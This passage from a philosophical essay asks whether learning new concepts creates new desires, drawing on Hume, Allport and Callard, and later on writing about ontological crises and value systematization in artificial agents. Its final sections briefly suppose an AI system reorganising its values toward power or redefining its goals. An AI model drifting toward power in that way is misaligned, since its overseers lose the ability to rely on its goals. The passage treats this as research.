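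This claim about new possible goals is hard to check, since people may have had the thought without writing it down. Nielsen's example of slavery has a better historical record. In 379, Gregory, the bishop of Nyssa, a small town in what is now Turkey, gave the first known sermon to condemn slavery outright. He argued that human beings are made in God's image, so nobody can have the authority to buy or sell them. Seneca had already argued that slaves deserved humane treatment, and people generally accepted that being freed was good for a slave, but neither view condemned slavery itself.

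Slaves presumably didn't need a bishop to make them want their freedom. What Gregory added was the idea that nobody should own anybody. This made it possible to aim at the end of slavery, as opposed to the freedom of one slave or a kinder master for another. And then almost nobody aimed at it. Nielsen says that the idea had to wait more than 1,200 years for others to rediscover it and slowly act on it. So for all that time there was a new possible goal and hardly any new wants. (By the time people did act on it, they mostly had other arguments, so we can't give Gregory's sermon much of the credit.)

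With kidneys, it took decades instead of centuries. Surgeons carried out the first successful kidney transplant in 1954, between identical twins, and within a few years people were considering donating to strangers. At first this rarely made sense medically, because patients' bodies rejected kidneys from anyone but close relatives. Drugs later made it feasible, but removing a kidney was still hard on the donor, and a 1971 psychiatric paper reported that people regarded the idea as "impulsive, suspect, and repugnant". In the 1990s, the surgeon Lloyd Ratner and his colleagues developed an easier operation. Joyce Roush, a nurse, heard about it at a conference in 1998 and told Ratner she would like to give a kidney to anyone who needed it. He was surprised, because all the donors he had met were giving to a relative or friend. In September 1999, her kidney went to a 13-year-old boy she had never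 met.

After the news came out, more than 50 people telephoned the hospital to volunteer. A few years later, Zell Kravinsky, a wealthy businessman, became the 134th person in the United States to give a kidney to a stranger, and several thousand people around the world have now done so. The timing of the calls suggests that hearing about Roush made people want to donate. But they heard several things at once: that one could give a kidney to a stranger, that a hospital would accept it, that the operation had become easier, and that an apparently sensible nurse had done it and was fine. Only the first is a concept, and many of the callers could probably have thought of it themselves.

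It also seems likely that they already wanted to help people. Kravinsky certainly did. He had given away millions of dollars and was looking for more to do when he read that about 1 in 4,000 donors die from the operation. He reasoned that to withhold a kidney from someone who would otherwise die is to value one's own life at 4,000 times a stranger's. If his own life is worth V to him and a stranger's is worth S, then by donating he loses V/4,000 on average and gains S, so he should refuse only if V is more than 4,000 times S. This leaves out pain, his family's fears and the years that a patient might live on dialysis. But even if we accept the argument, it can persuade only somebody who already gives some weight to S, so the new want comes from an existing concern for strangers.

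Nielsen's own case shows that having the concept isn't enough to make someone donate a kidney. He understands the act as well as anyone, has friends who have done it, and admits that he has no good argument against it. He hasn't donated because the idea frightens and repels him, and he suspects that some of the medical reasons he gives are excuses. But he feels a discomfort that he could hardly have felt in 1950, when kidney donation wasn't something he could feel guilty about not doing. Perhaps he wants to donate and his fear is stronger, or perhaps he only wants not to be the kind of person who refuses. Either would be a new want of a sort, even though it hasn't led him to donate.

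### Concepts that people need

In most of these cases, people had a problem before anyone had the concept. Wood wanted a man to leave her alone, slaves wanted their freedom, and patients needed kidneys. This suggests that wants often explain concepts, as well as being explained by them.

Queloz (2025), in *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, asks what makes one concept better than another. He starts from the idea that the concepts people use determine which reasons they can respond to, which favours the shaping view. Someone who thinks in terms of blasphemy has a reason not to tell certain jokes. If he gave up the concept he wouldn't have that reason, although he might still keep quiet out of politeness. A concept can therefore guide action as well as describe, and Queloz gives chivalry and gaslighting as other examples. But he also asks what reasons people have for using such concepts, and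 proposes to answer by looking at what they need a concept for, given what they care about. Thomasson credits him with a method for finding this out, which he calls reverse engineering. The method is to take a concept people already have and work out what it does for them that has made it worth keeping.

Queloz aims to evaluate concepts, not to measure where desires come from. But if he is right that needs explain why people have many of their concepts, the problem with colour words is general. People may care about what a concept picks out even if the concept didn't make them care. "Sexual harassment" is an especially clear example, because we know harassment was a problem before the term existed.

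The people who learn a concept are often not the people who first needed it. A woman who started work in 2020 may have learned about sexual harassment from a training video before anyone had harassed her. Wood's needs explain why the concept existed, but not what this woman wants. She already wanted to be safe, but if she now wants an employer with a good complaints procedure, the concept may be a large part of the reason.

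Sometimes a concept meets the needs of people who use it against others. Thomasson points out that American racial laws used words such as "quadroon" and "octoroon" to discriminate between people with different amounts of African ancestry. These words were useful to the lawmakers but not to a man whom the law called an octoroon. He might well come to want a court to rule that he wasn't one. His want would depend on a concept that other people had developed for their own purposes, and he would have been better off if they had never developed it.

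A concept can also meet a need without its users thinking about that need. Queloz calls this "instrumentality without instrumental mentality". People need promises because they have to be able to rely on each other. But as Rawls argued, the practice would lose its point if everyone felt free to break a promise whenever breaking it seemed better on the whole. It works only if people treat having promised as a reason in itself. So the need to rely on others can explain why promises exist, even though a particular person keeps his promise because he made it. A herder who returns a borrowed ram only because he may want to borrow it again hasn't quite grasped the idea of a promise, and he would lose his reason to return the ram if he planned to move away.

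## Whether new wants are only old wants in a new form

Suppose the herder is about to move away, will never need to borrow a ram again, and returns the one he borrowed anyway because he promised. He seems to have been moved by the promise alone. A defender of the enabling view will look for an older want that explains what he did. Perhaps the herder wants to think of himself as honest, or dreads the owner's curses. The defender can nearly always point to some such want, and many philosophers think there has to be one.

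### The Humean argument

The idea comes from Hume, who argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone can't move anyone to act. People can learn by reasoning what causes what, but this won't motivate someone who cares about neither the cause nor the effect. Hume applied the point to numbers with the example of a merchant, who adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and buy things at market. Someone with no debts and nothing to buy could do the same sum and have no reason to act on the answer.

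Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, divides the theory into two claims. The first is that every action requires a desire, and that a desire plus a belief about how to satisfy it is enough for action. The second, which matters more here, is that reasoning can change what people desire only if it starts from something they already desire. A new concept lets people form new beliefs and draw new conclusions, but if Sinhababu is right, reasoning with that concept can produce a new want only if it starts from an older one.

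The view that new wants are only old wants in a new form treats very different cases in the same way. A child who already wants to share fairly learns that five each would be fair. A batter hitting .299 already wants admiration or a better contract, and believes that hitting .300 will help him get it. A chess player already wants to win, and learns that she can do so by checkmating her opponent.

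Nearly everyone agrees that hunger, thirst and lust move people, and that reasoning doesn't produce them. Sinhababu argues that it is simpler to explain all action by desires like these than to add another process without equally clear examples. May (2013), in *Because I Believe It’s the Right Thing to Do*, doubts that simplicity is a good guide in psychology. Psychologists have, for example, come to distinguish several kinds of memory.

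May states the disagreement using Thomas Nagel's distinction between motivated and unmotivated desires. A motivated desire is one a person has for a reason, such as wanting a painkiller because she believes it will relieve her headache. An unmotivated desire is one a person just finds himself with, such as a sudden wish to touch somebody's elbow. Humeans hold that all final desires are unmotivated. Their opponents, the rationalists, think someone can come to want to return a lost wallet, for its own sake, simply by concluding that it would be best.

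The Humean view is narrower than the claim that every new want is an old one plus information. As May points out, Humeans can accept that a moving experience, a habit or a blow from a hammer gives somebody a new final desire, and deny only that reasoning can. If years of habit made the herder want 100 sheep for their own sake, his want would not be only an old one in a new form, but Hume's argument would still stand.

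### Making a vague end definite

Aristotle said that people deliberate about what leads to their ends and not about the ends themselves. Aurel Kolnai disagreed in his 1962 paper *Deliberation Is of Ends*. David Wiggins argued in the 1970s that, for Aristotle, what leads to an end includes what the end consists of as well as what would cause it. A man who wants to be a good father may have plenty of time and money for it and still not know what that would amount to in his case. Henry Richardson later developed this into a general account in which people reason about their final ends by making them more specific and checking that the result fits their other commitments.

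Humeans can reply that specification is only another way to get from an old want to a new one. Sinhababu defines beliefs about means broadly, to include beliefs about what would constitute the thing one wants. On this view, the herder wants a big herd, believes that 100 sheep would be one, and so wants 100 sheep.

But whether a road leads to market doesn't depend on what the traveller decides, whereas the herder has to decide whether a big herd is 90 sheep, 100 sheep or as many as the hill will feed. His older want for a big herd doesn't explain why he chose 100. His counting in tens explains it better. Similarly, a child can't work out from her wish to be fair whether the hard worker should get five cookies or seven.

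Specification therefore shows that concepts can affect what people want without adding to what they know about means, but it doesn't show that the new want is independent of the old one. If the herder stops caring about having a big herd, he should also stop caring about having a hundred animals. This holds even when the older want is final. Someone who values a friendship for its own sake, and regards Sunday dinners as part of it, doesn't want the dinners merely as a means, but she would probably lose interest in them if the friendship ended.

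### Imagination and older desires

Bernard Williams, who is often thought to side with Hume, held that reason can motivate people only by connecting with some motivation they already have, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998). But he thought deliberation could do more than find means to what people already want. In a passage quoted in the blog post *williams on internal and external 3* (2016), he wrote that "the imagination can create new possibilities and new desires", and that people can lose a desire when they get a more concrete sense of what satisfying it would involve.

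Suppose a woman who has always planned to be a farmer imagines milking cows at five on a January morning and finds she no longer wants to be one. She then reads about a man who walked across Spain, imagines doing the same, and finds she wants to. Her older wants may not have determined where her imagination would lead. *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason* attributes to Williams the view that imagination, rather than rules, guides deliberation, so there is sometimes no definite answer to what a person has reason to do. If so, it seems odd to say that her wish to walk across Spain was already there in another form.

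Sinhababu thinks imagination only strengthens desires people already have. He retells Hume's story of Themistocles, who had a secret plan to burn the other Greeks' ships and make Athens supreme at sea. The Athenians sent Aristides to hear the plan. He reported that it was very advantageous but terribly unjust, and they voted against it. Hume doubted that this showed a great love of justice, because the Athenians knew only that they were giving up an "advantage". They might have voted differently if they could have pictured the burning ships. On this account, a concept can affect a choice without adding a want, by changing how vividly people imagine something they already wanted.

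Stephen Darwall's example of Roberta is a harder case for Humeans. Roberta grows up in comfort and is only vaguely aware that people elsewhere suffer. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the American South, who are poorly paid and have lung disease. The film shocks her, and she starts handing out leaflets for a boycott for a few hours a week. Darwall argues that she need not have had any earlier desire to relieve suffering.

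Sinhababu replies that Roberta's shock is evidence of such a desire, since people are dismayed to learn that things are further from what they want than they had thought. Nothing in her sheltered life had brought the desire to mind. He compares it to his own strong desire that his mother be safe, which he rarely thinks about because she usually is. He also imagines Pinkerton, a man with a streak of sadism who dislikes working-class people. Pinkerton sees the film, pictures the workers' lives just as clearly as Roberta does, and looks for a summer job helping the company fight the union.

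Pinkerton's case shows that the film isn't enough to make someone want to help. But the difference between him and Roberta needn't have been a desire. May suggests that Roberta could have had only a disposition to form a desire on coming to a certain belief. Such a disposition isn't itself a desire, just as a man who would fall in love with a certain woman if he met her is not already in love with her.

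If Roberta had the desire all along, it should sometimes have shown earlier, for example when a classmate's father died. If she had seen plenty of suffering and never minded, the desire would look like something Sinhababu had invented to save his theory.

May also points out that people commonly explain an action by saying that someone "thought it was the right thing to do", without mentioning a desire. He found over 35 million web pages with such explanations, and about 4.5 million that mentioned wanting to do the right thing. This is evidence of how people talk, but they may leave out the desire because it is obvious.

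Even Humeans disagree about whether deliberation can change final desires. Sinhababu says it never does, according to a review of his later book, *Humean Nature*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He accuses Michael Smith of "treachery" for accepting the Humean view of motivation while allowing that deliberation can change final desires.

### When a means outlives its purpose

Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that adults' motives grow out of earlier ones but often stop depending on them. In one of his examples, a man who first went to sea to earn a living is now a wealthy banker, yet he longs for the sea more than ever. In another, a good workman can't bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when his high standards cost him money. Allport compared such motives to a tree, which grew from a seed but no longer gets its nourishment from it.

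The banker is only an illustration, and a defender of the enabling view could say that he misses being young, not the sea. But Allport also cited experiments. In one, a researcher irritated rats' ears twice, four days apart, with collodion, a sticky liquid. A month after the experiment began, the ears looked normal under a microscope, but the rats were still cleaning them much more than untreated rats did. In industrial studies, workers who had sped up for special incentives kept up the pace after the incentives ended.

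These results show that behaviour can outlast its original cause, but not that a new want has replaced the old one. The rats may just have had a nervous habit. Allport also mentions a mollusc that burrows in the sand in time with the tides and keeps doing so for several days in a laboratory, presumably without any desire to follow the tides.

Robert Woodworth had proposed an earlier version of this idea, in which the mechanisms people use to get what they want can become drives themselves. The psychologist William McDougall objected that if practice turned activities into motives, the activities people had practised most should motivate them most. Yet adults have walked and dressed themselves for years, and usually do so only for some other purpose. Allport agreed that Woodworth had stated the idea badly, and amended it to say that a skill motivates people only while they are still mastering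 it. On this view, art, science and love can hold someone's interest for a lifetime because nobody ever perfects them.

The amended version seems to fit step counters, which reset every night, and school rankings, in which a school can always fall. It fits the herder less well, because his interest in the number should fade once he has 100 sheep, unless keeping exactly 100 is a constant struggle.

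In most of Allport's examples, people's wants change through practice rather than through learning a new concept. But they may need a concept before the practice can begin. The herder can't work towards the number 100 until he can count. Once he can, years of pursuing it for the milk may make him want it for its own sake.

### Values that people do not yet grasp

Some people set out to acquire a new value, unlike the sailor, who didn't set out to love the sea. Agnes Callard calls this aspiration. One example in her 2018 book *Aspiration* is a student who takes a music appreciation class. The student wants to value classical music as music lovers do, but doesn't yet, and may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony.

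It is puzzling how a student could deliberately acquire a new value. If the value follows from what she already values, it doesn't seem new, but if it doesn't follow, she seems to have no reason to pursue it. Callard answers that the student acts on a value she only dimly understands, and knows that her understanding is inadequate.

As a Humean will say, the student already wants to become a music lover and is taking the class as a means to that. But this desire doesn't explain how she judges her progress. Suppose she signed up partly to impress her cultured friends. If that were all she wanted, she could stop once she could talk convincingly about Mahler. If she also aspired to love music, she would feel she was still missing something. She might later judge her old motive by her new value and be embarrassed that she had ever cared about impressing people.

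The woman with the infected wound in 1900 could say what she wanted a cure to do, but the music student can say only that she wants to hear whatever music lovers hear. She has to take their word that there is something worth hearing. Learning what a fugue is may help her notice more, but people can learn all the definitions and still be bored, so she probably has to do a lot of listening as well.

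Sometimes people can't judge a new way of life until they have lived it. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that having a first child is like this for many people. They don't know what it will be like, and it may change what they want. Asking parents doesn't settle whether to have a child, because parents may be judging by preferences they acquired by becoming parents.

In such cases the experience seems to change preferences more than the concept does. People who are deciding whether to have a child already know what a child is, so learning the concept can't be what changes their preferences. Allport describes women who never wanted their babies and at first look after them only because they fear the neighbours or the law. In his account, caring for the child gradually makes them love it, and they go on loving it even if it grows up to be a criminal who drains their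 savings.

One could say that these women gain a new concept, of what it is like to love one's own child, and some philosophers do use the word "concept" this way. But if people can get the concept only by having the experience, no comparison can show whether the concept or the experience changed what they wanted.

New wants are easier to tell apart from old wants in a new form when people understand similar experiences differently. Two men might each spend a night in the hills without food, one because he is lost and the other because he is a pilgrim on a fast. If only the pilgrim wants to do it again, hunger and cold alone can't explain why. His idea of what he was doing probably matters, but what he wanted when he set out may matter too.

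### Tracing every want to status or pleasure

In *Desiring the Bad Under the Guise of the Good*, Hawkins gives another example involving Frances, the schoolgirl who might want to be a detective. Frances likes her lunch to "come out even". If her sandwich takes her twelve bites, she also eats her pickle in twelve bites and drinks her milk in twelve sips. She needs to count to do this, and eating this way doesn't seem to serve any other purpose. Hawkins thinks it just appeals to her.

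A defender of the enabling view might say that Frances does it for pleasure, or for the approval of Albert, the friend who taught her. The second explanation is a good one because we could test it by seeing whether she still does it when she eats alone, or after she has quarrelled with him.

Pleasure is a less satisfactory explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire, some philosophers think that people usually feel pleasure because they are getting what they want. If Frances is pleased that her lunch came out even, she may be pleased because she already wanted it to. Humeans also don't need to trace every want to pleasure. Hume thought that an injured person often wants his enemy to suffer, regardless of any pleasure or advantage to himself.

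Explanations this general are also poor at predicting what a particular person will want. Allport complained that McDougall attributed a mother's devotion, a philanthropist's kindness and a collector's love of bric-a-brac all to the parental instinct. If the same instinct can lead to any of these, we can't use it to predict who will collect bric-a-brac.

The same goes for status. One herder keeps 100 sheep, his neighbour keeps 12 magnificent ones, and a third man gives his flock away and becomes a hermit. All three could be after status. If a theory would have fitted whatever they did, we can't use it to predict what any of them will want.

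Suppose there are ten things the herder might take up. The bare theory that he will seek status gives each a probability of about 1/10, if it gives them any. A more specific theory is that he will do what his neighbours admire. They admire large flocks, so this theory gives a probability of 6/10 to his building one up. If he does, the evidence favours the specific theory by 6 to 1. Becoming a hermit would have counted against that theory.

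The status theory is useful only if it specifies what the herder thinks will bring him status, which depends partly on his concepts and his neighbours'. If none of them could count, none of them could admire a flock for numbering exactly 100. So even if he wants status, the concept of a hundred still helps explain what he pursues.

The shaping view can be just as empty. If its defenders say only that concepts sometimes create wants, nothing the herder does could count against their view. They need to say which concepts create wants, in whom and under what conditions.

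### When the older want is gone

Defenders of the enabling view should concede that people can acquire new final wants, since the Humean argument rules out only those that come from reasoning. They should also concede that a vague old want doesn't fully explain the definite one that replaces it. They can still maintain that new final wants are rare and come from habit or experience.

Defenders of the shaping view should concede that understanding something isn't enough to make a person want it, as Pinkerton shows, and that most of the new wants described so far had a plausible older want behind them. Even if a person can't think of an older want, that doesn't prove there wasn't one.

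After these concessions, the two sides still disagree about what happens when the older want is gone. Hume made a clear prediction about this. If he wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, he will stop wanting it once someone convinces him that it isn't. If he wants to do something only as a means, he will become indifferent to it when he learns that it doesn't work. In a later article, Sinhababu describes more exactly how reasoning creates and removes such desires. Reasoning creates a desire for M when it combines a desire for E with the belief that M would make E more likely, or roughly

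P(E | M) > P(E)

and it removes the desire for M when it breaks up that combination.

This is why taking away the herder's wish for more milk, or his belief that 100 sheep will provide it, is informative. Satisfying the wish in some other way is a weaker test, because a herder whose family has had enough milk today will want more tomorrow. A permanent supply from a neighbour's cows would be a better test, as long as he trusts it to continue.

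A want that specifies an older one should survive this test. For example, a herder who wanted 100 sheep because that was his idea of a big herd never wanted them for the milk. To test for specification, one would have to convince him that 80 sheep already make a big herd. If he is then content with 80, he didn't want 100 for its own sake.

The mollusc example shows that persistence alone isn't enough, so it matters whether the herder would rebuild his flock after a storm. The test should also last long enough for habits to fade, which may take months or years.

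Even if his want passes all these tests, it may have come from years of practice rather than from learning to count. Separating the two requires comparing him with people who have done the same work without the concept. The comparison could involve two groups of herders, only one of which can count. A merchant pays both groups well to keep their barns full, and every barn has exactly 100 stalls. After ten years he stops paying, and everyone gets a bigger barn and more grass. If the herders who can count still keep exactly 100 sheep, even though it leaves them worse off, while the others let their flocks grow, the concept has made a difference that practice and payment can't explain. If both groups let their flocks grow, the herders who could count probably wanted only the money.

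## Whether new understanding must change existing values

Learning to count gives the herder one new concept and leaves the rest of his thinking much as it was. But sometimes people have to replace a large part of how they see the world, and this may threaten wants they already have. Suppose a woman has tried all her life to do God's will, and then stops believing in God. She can't carry on as before, because she no longer thinks there is a divine will to follow. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* uses loss of faith as its example of what can happen to an agent, human or not, when its model of reality changes. The believer's old goals may stop making sense, and she has to work out new preferences that fit her new view.

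The essayist Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) asked in 2022 whether something like this happens whenever a mind comes to understand a great deal more. He is mainly concerned with artificial minds that might surpass their makers, but most of his reasons would apply to people too.

### Why new ideas might bring new values

tsvibt uses "values" to mean any way in which parts of a mind control the mind, each other or the world. He says a thermostat has values only at a stretch, though it controls the temperature of a room. He admits he uses his terms loosely, and hopes the resulting inconsistencies will show where better concepts are needed.

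He argues that an idea influences the parts of the mind that use it. Suppose the herder learns to calculate each ewe's average milk yield and starts selling the ewes with the lowest averages. He could check the sums, but even if they are correct, using an average is a choice. An average treats a ewe that gives two litres every week the same as one that gives four litres one week and none the next. If he had learned to judge ewes by their worst week, he would have sold different ones. A method that seems neutral can therefore affect what the herder does without his noticing.

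Understanding also needs an agent to apply and extend it. A computer simulation of a coffee cup contains some knowledge of coffee cups, but somebody has to do more work before anything can use that knowledge to pick up a cup or talk about one. Most ideas are unfinished, so somebody also has to find out how they apply to new cases. Benson-Tilsen concludes that new understanding always comes with agency. He grants that the agency need not be new, since a person who thinks of an idea and fits it into the rest of her thinking is much the same agent afterwards. But people get most of their ideas from others, and a mind that acquires understanding faster than it can absorb it will have to rely on some other agency to use it.

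An idea that people seek for one purpose often serves other purposes too. Scientists first studied radioactive materials out of curiosity and in the hope of abundant energy, and what they learned made nuclear weapons possible.

His last main reason is that agents have to state their values in some language, by which he means their whole set of concepts. When an agent's concepts change, there may be several ways to restate its old values in the new concepts.

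### The integration dilemma

Benson-Tilsen thinks that an agent who gains a lot of new understanding faces a dilemma. If the agent fully integrates the understanding, its values shift. If it hardly integrates the understanding at all, the understanding comes with a second agent that conflicts with the first. The herder, for example, could study veterinary medicine and come to see his flock as a vet does, or he could leave the thinking to a vet, who will have her own views about what to do with his sheep.

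But Benson-Tilsen also doubts that values have to shift. An agent could use its new understanding to find possible actions, and take only those whose consequences have a clear meaning in its old language. Suppose the herder wants a healthy flock, and has always taken this to mean sheep that eat well and don't die young. If the vet says that draining a pond will kill a parasite and save several lambs a year, he can agree without learning any of her concepts. If she offers to treat sheep for an infection that will never make them ill, he can't tell from his idea of health whether the treatment would be an improvement, so he leaves them untreated.

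This policy has drawbacks. He will turn down some advice that he would have welcomed if he had understood it. He also relies on the vet to describe the consequences in his terms, so she can still steer him. And an agent that is too cautious may lose out to others. In the November 2025 essay *Ah Motiva 2*, tsvibt imagines a parliament that can't understand a powerful new technology. Power will pass to whoever can use the technology, even if the members believe they can deal with anything people bring before them. The parliament would then be unable to act on the values it had kept.

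### A narrower meaning of "values"

On this broad definition, it is hardly surprising that new understanding brings new values. If an idea has any effect on what a person does, it is already exerting control. The claim is more interesting if "values" means final desires, but then most of the argument fails. The herder sells different ewes once he has learned about averages, but he still does it for the milk, and he would change his method if someone showed him a better one. It takes an agent to apply an idea, but it can be the same agent as before, with the same desires. The physicists' discoveries helped people to destroy cities, but people had wanted to destroy cities long before. (The discoveries did create some new possible goals, since nobody could have wanted to abolish nuclear weapons in 1800.)

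The dilemma is also weaker. Someone can learn veterinary medicine, use it every day, and still care about the same sheep for the same reasons. If he hires a vet instead, the vet will have her own desires, but they needn't conflict with his.

In an essay about artificial minds, Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt, 2023) says something close to the enabling view himself. If an agent fundamentally wants only one thing, it will use whatever it learns to pursue it. An observer could then predict the overall result without understanding the agent's ideas, just as we can guess that Garry Kasparov will win a game of chess even though we can't follow his thinking and he keeps changing his mind about the position. But this assumes that the agent's fundamental want doesn't change when its ideas do. Benson-Tilsen thinks our present concepts of values are too unclear to explain what determines a mind's direction.

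The argument from language still holds under the narrower definition, because final desires depend on concepts as much as other desires do. But it doesn't apply to every new idea. When the herder learned to count, he still had his old concepts of sheep and milk, and nothing he wanted became unclear. The problem arises when new concepts replace the ones used to state an agent's desires.

### Making things possible and making them happen

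Someone who thinks that understanding doesn't change desires may say that it only makes things possible. In another essay from 2022, Benson-Tilsen distinguishes making things possible from making them happen. A lens maker who doesn't know that glass bends different colours of light by different amounts will be puzzled when her lenses produce coloured blurs. Learning this makes it possible for her to design better lenses, but she still has to make them. He finds the distinction intuitive, and would like it to be real because making things possible seems safer, but he has several doubts about it.

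People can't make anything possible without making something happen. To build a house they need a hammer, so somebody has to forge the hammerhead, and to understand how something works they may need to run experiments. A step along a path is both a movement and preparation for the next step. He also suspects that whether thinking is only preparation depends on the mind doing it. And if new understanding does bring new agency, then a mind that makes enough things possible will also tend to make things happen.

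The hammer example does not undermine the enabling view, because a smith can forge a hammer without gaining any new desire. It is more important that a concept's effect on what someone wants depends on the rest of their mind. For example, a doctor may treat a step count only as data, while the patient wearing the device may treat it as a goal.

Benson-Tilsen also suggests that making something possible might mean bringing many different goals closer, while making something happen brings only a few closer. By this standard, counting mostly makes things possible. It would help the herder whether he wanted 100 sheep, a fair division of cookies or an end to his debts. Working towards 10,000 steps a day helps with far fewer goals. That may be one reason measures with targets seem more likely than bare number concepts to take over what people want.

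### Restating a goal in a new model

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way for an artificial agent to restate its goal when its model changes. He assumes that the agent has a number for how desirable each state in its state space is. Suppose it wants to keep a place at a certain temperature, and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If its makers give it a model based on quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it may no longer be able to tell which states it wants.

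An agent could avoid the problem by wanting only certain sensations, since these don't depend on its model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent usually care about what it does to the world, and because the agent might tamper with its own sensory signals. The herder would presumably refuse a pill that made him see 100 sheep.

De Blanc's method matches each new state s with one or more old states o. If φ(o | s) is the probability that s corresponds to o, then

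new value of s = Σ φ(o | s) × old value of o

where the sum runs over all the old states. To find these probabilities, a program looks for translations in both directions that let each model predict, as accurately as possible, what the other says about the results of actions and what the agent will see. The names of the states play no part.

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The program matched each of the new places except the middle one with a single old place. It matched the middle one with the old second and third places, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496.

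| New place | Matching old place | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the old third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Second | 0 | 0 |
| Third | Second or third, about equally | 0 | About 0.5 |
| Fourth | Third | 0 | 1 |
| Fifth | Fourth | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's agent wanted to stand at the right end, so it didn't matter what the middle place corresponded to. The last column shows what would have happened if it had wanted to stand in the third of its four places.

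Choosing a value of 0.5 affects what the agent should do, even though it looks like a sensible compromise. Suppose the agent can stay in the middle place or take a gamble that gives it a 60% chance of reaching the fourth place and otherwise leaves it somewhere worthless. It should gamble if the middle place is worth 0.5, but stay if the middle place counts as the old third place and is therefore worth 1. The agent can't find out which value is right by exploring the corridor, because its old model had no middle place for it to like or dislike. So even an agent that only wants to keep its old goal has to acquire a new attitude towards the middle place.

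De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The program reached different answers from different starting points, and he reports the best of ten attempts. He suggests that researchers find out how people handle the same problem.

People may find it easier, because most of their wants serve other wants. Someone who keeps her room at 20 degrees because she likes to be comfortable can keep doing that whatever physicists say about atoms. De Blanc's method uses only the predictions of the two models, not the agent's reason for having its goal. The woman who lost her faith may have gone to church partly for the company, in which case she can look for company elsewhere. But if she wanted to do God's will for its own sake, she has no underlying want to guide her. She might decide that doing God's will had always meant being kind, but her new view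 of the world doesn't require that conclusion.

Some concepts are much easier to translate. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, such as people from different cultures or a human and a machine, who make the same predictions about a pair of observations but explain them with different hidden quantities. Each quantity accounts for everything that connects the two observations. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the first agent can be certain of working out her quantity from the second agent's, whatever his is, only if either observation alone would be enough to determine hers. This is because the second agent might use one of the observations as his explanation. They also show that the result holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met.

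The standard example is the temperature of a gas in thermal equilibrium. An agent can work out the temperature from either of two distant parts of the gas, and once it knows the temperature, the details of one part give no further information about the other. If an agent's desires depend only on such a quantity, they should carry over to the new concepts. If the old quantity T is a function f(N) of the new quantity N, an agent that gave each temperature the value U(T) can now use U(f(N)).

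Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is about concepts, not values, and assumes that both agents make the same predictions. People often change their concepts because the old ones led to bad predictions. De Blanc's agent expected to cross the corridor in three steps but needs four, so the theorem does not apply to it.

### What it takes to want blueberries

*Ah Motiva 2* asks whether a mind's values could be separated from the rest of it. tsvibt describes reaching for some blueberries and asks where in him the value lies. To like blueberries he has to know what they are, and he learned this partly by seeing and handling them. Years of picking them have also trained his eyes to notice them quickly. He concludes that his hands, or something else that does the same job, are part of what makes it true that he values blueberries, rather than just tools that some deep part of his brain uses to get them.

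Benson-Tilsen makes a similar point about friendship. If a person lost all her knowledge of a friend, she might still feel some warmth when she saw him, but it would probably fade because she would no longer know how to spend time with him. Benson-Tilsen answers "Maybe!" to the question of whether a better-organised mind could keep its values separate from its other abilities. He claims only that human values are not separate in this way at present.

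If he is right, new understanding can affect a value even when the agent doesn't intend to change it. But his argument doesn't show that every change in an ability changes a value. Whether the value changes depends on whether the agent can still pick out the same thing. He says, for example, that if he had different but equally versatile hands, he could learn to refer to blueberries about as well as he does now.

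New understanding can also reveal what somebody already wanted. Suppose a man who has moved from Canada to Finland learns that the "blueberries" he has been picking there are bilberries, a related fruit. If he wanted that fruit, whatever it was, he has only learned its name. If he wanted the fruit he knew in Canada, he has been picking the wrong one. In either case, the discovery needn't change his desire. Benson-Tilsen thinks reference is open to future discoveries like this one because it aims at what a thing really is.

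Some values are open in a further sense, because they concern how to deal with new ideas. People who want a parliament to govern them needn't have particular laws in mind. They want it to decide matters that nobody has thought of yet, so its decisions can change a great deal while they go on wanting the same thing. This partly answers the dilemma, since an agent can integrate new ideas without losing a value of this kind. But few wants are like this, and the herder's wish for 100 sheep isn't.

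### Replacing many values with a simpler one

People may also change their values to make them simpler. Ngo (2023), in *Value systematization*, defines this as coming to see one's existing values as examples or special cases of a simpler and broader value. He begins with people, but he worries that artificial systems might reorganise acceptable values into dangerous ones. For example, a system that values curiosity and gathering resources might come to value power.

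Ngo compares this process to how beliefs change. Physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Similarly, utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about total welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions. People balance simplicity against the evidence when they revise beliefs, and against keeping their existing values when they revise values. Ngo thinks utilitarians give up a lot for simplicity, and someone who becomes an environmentalist by bringing together many separate worries about nature gives up less.

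Fear of death might develop in a similar way. A small child may be afraid of deep water, fierce dogs and high ledges without connecting them. When she learns what death is, she can see that all of these might kill her, and the separate fears may become a single fear that also covers things that had never frightened her.

The process can also weaken an old value. Ngo imagines someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever lying is useful. Honesty has changed from a final end into a means, the opposite of what happened to Allport's sailor.

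One reader objected that someone who values X, Y and Z has no reason to value a simpler W instead just because she discovers that W would lead to all three. She might use W as a shortcut, but she should still check it against X, Y and Z. The reader thinks people still drift towards broader values because they forget that W was only a shortcut. This sounds a lot like Nguyen's stories of people who forgot why they had put on a step counter.

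Ngo replied that X, Y and Z often give no clear answer when they conflict. Many people think it is right to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one, but wrong to push somebody onto the tracks to save the several. They may also believe that the choice between using a lever and using one's hands makes no moral difference. A simpler value would settle the matter, though people would perhaps have to give up one of these convictions.

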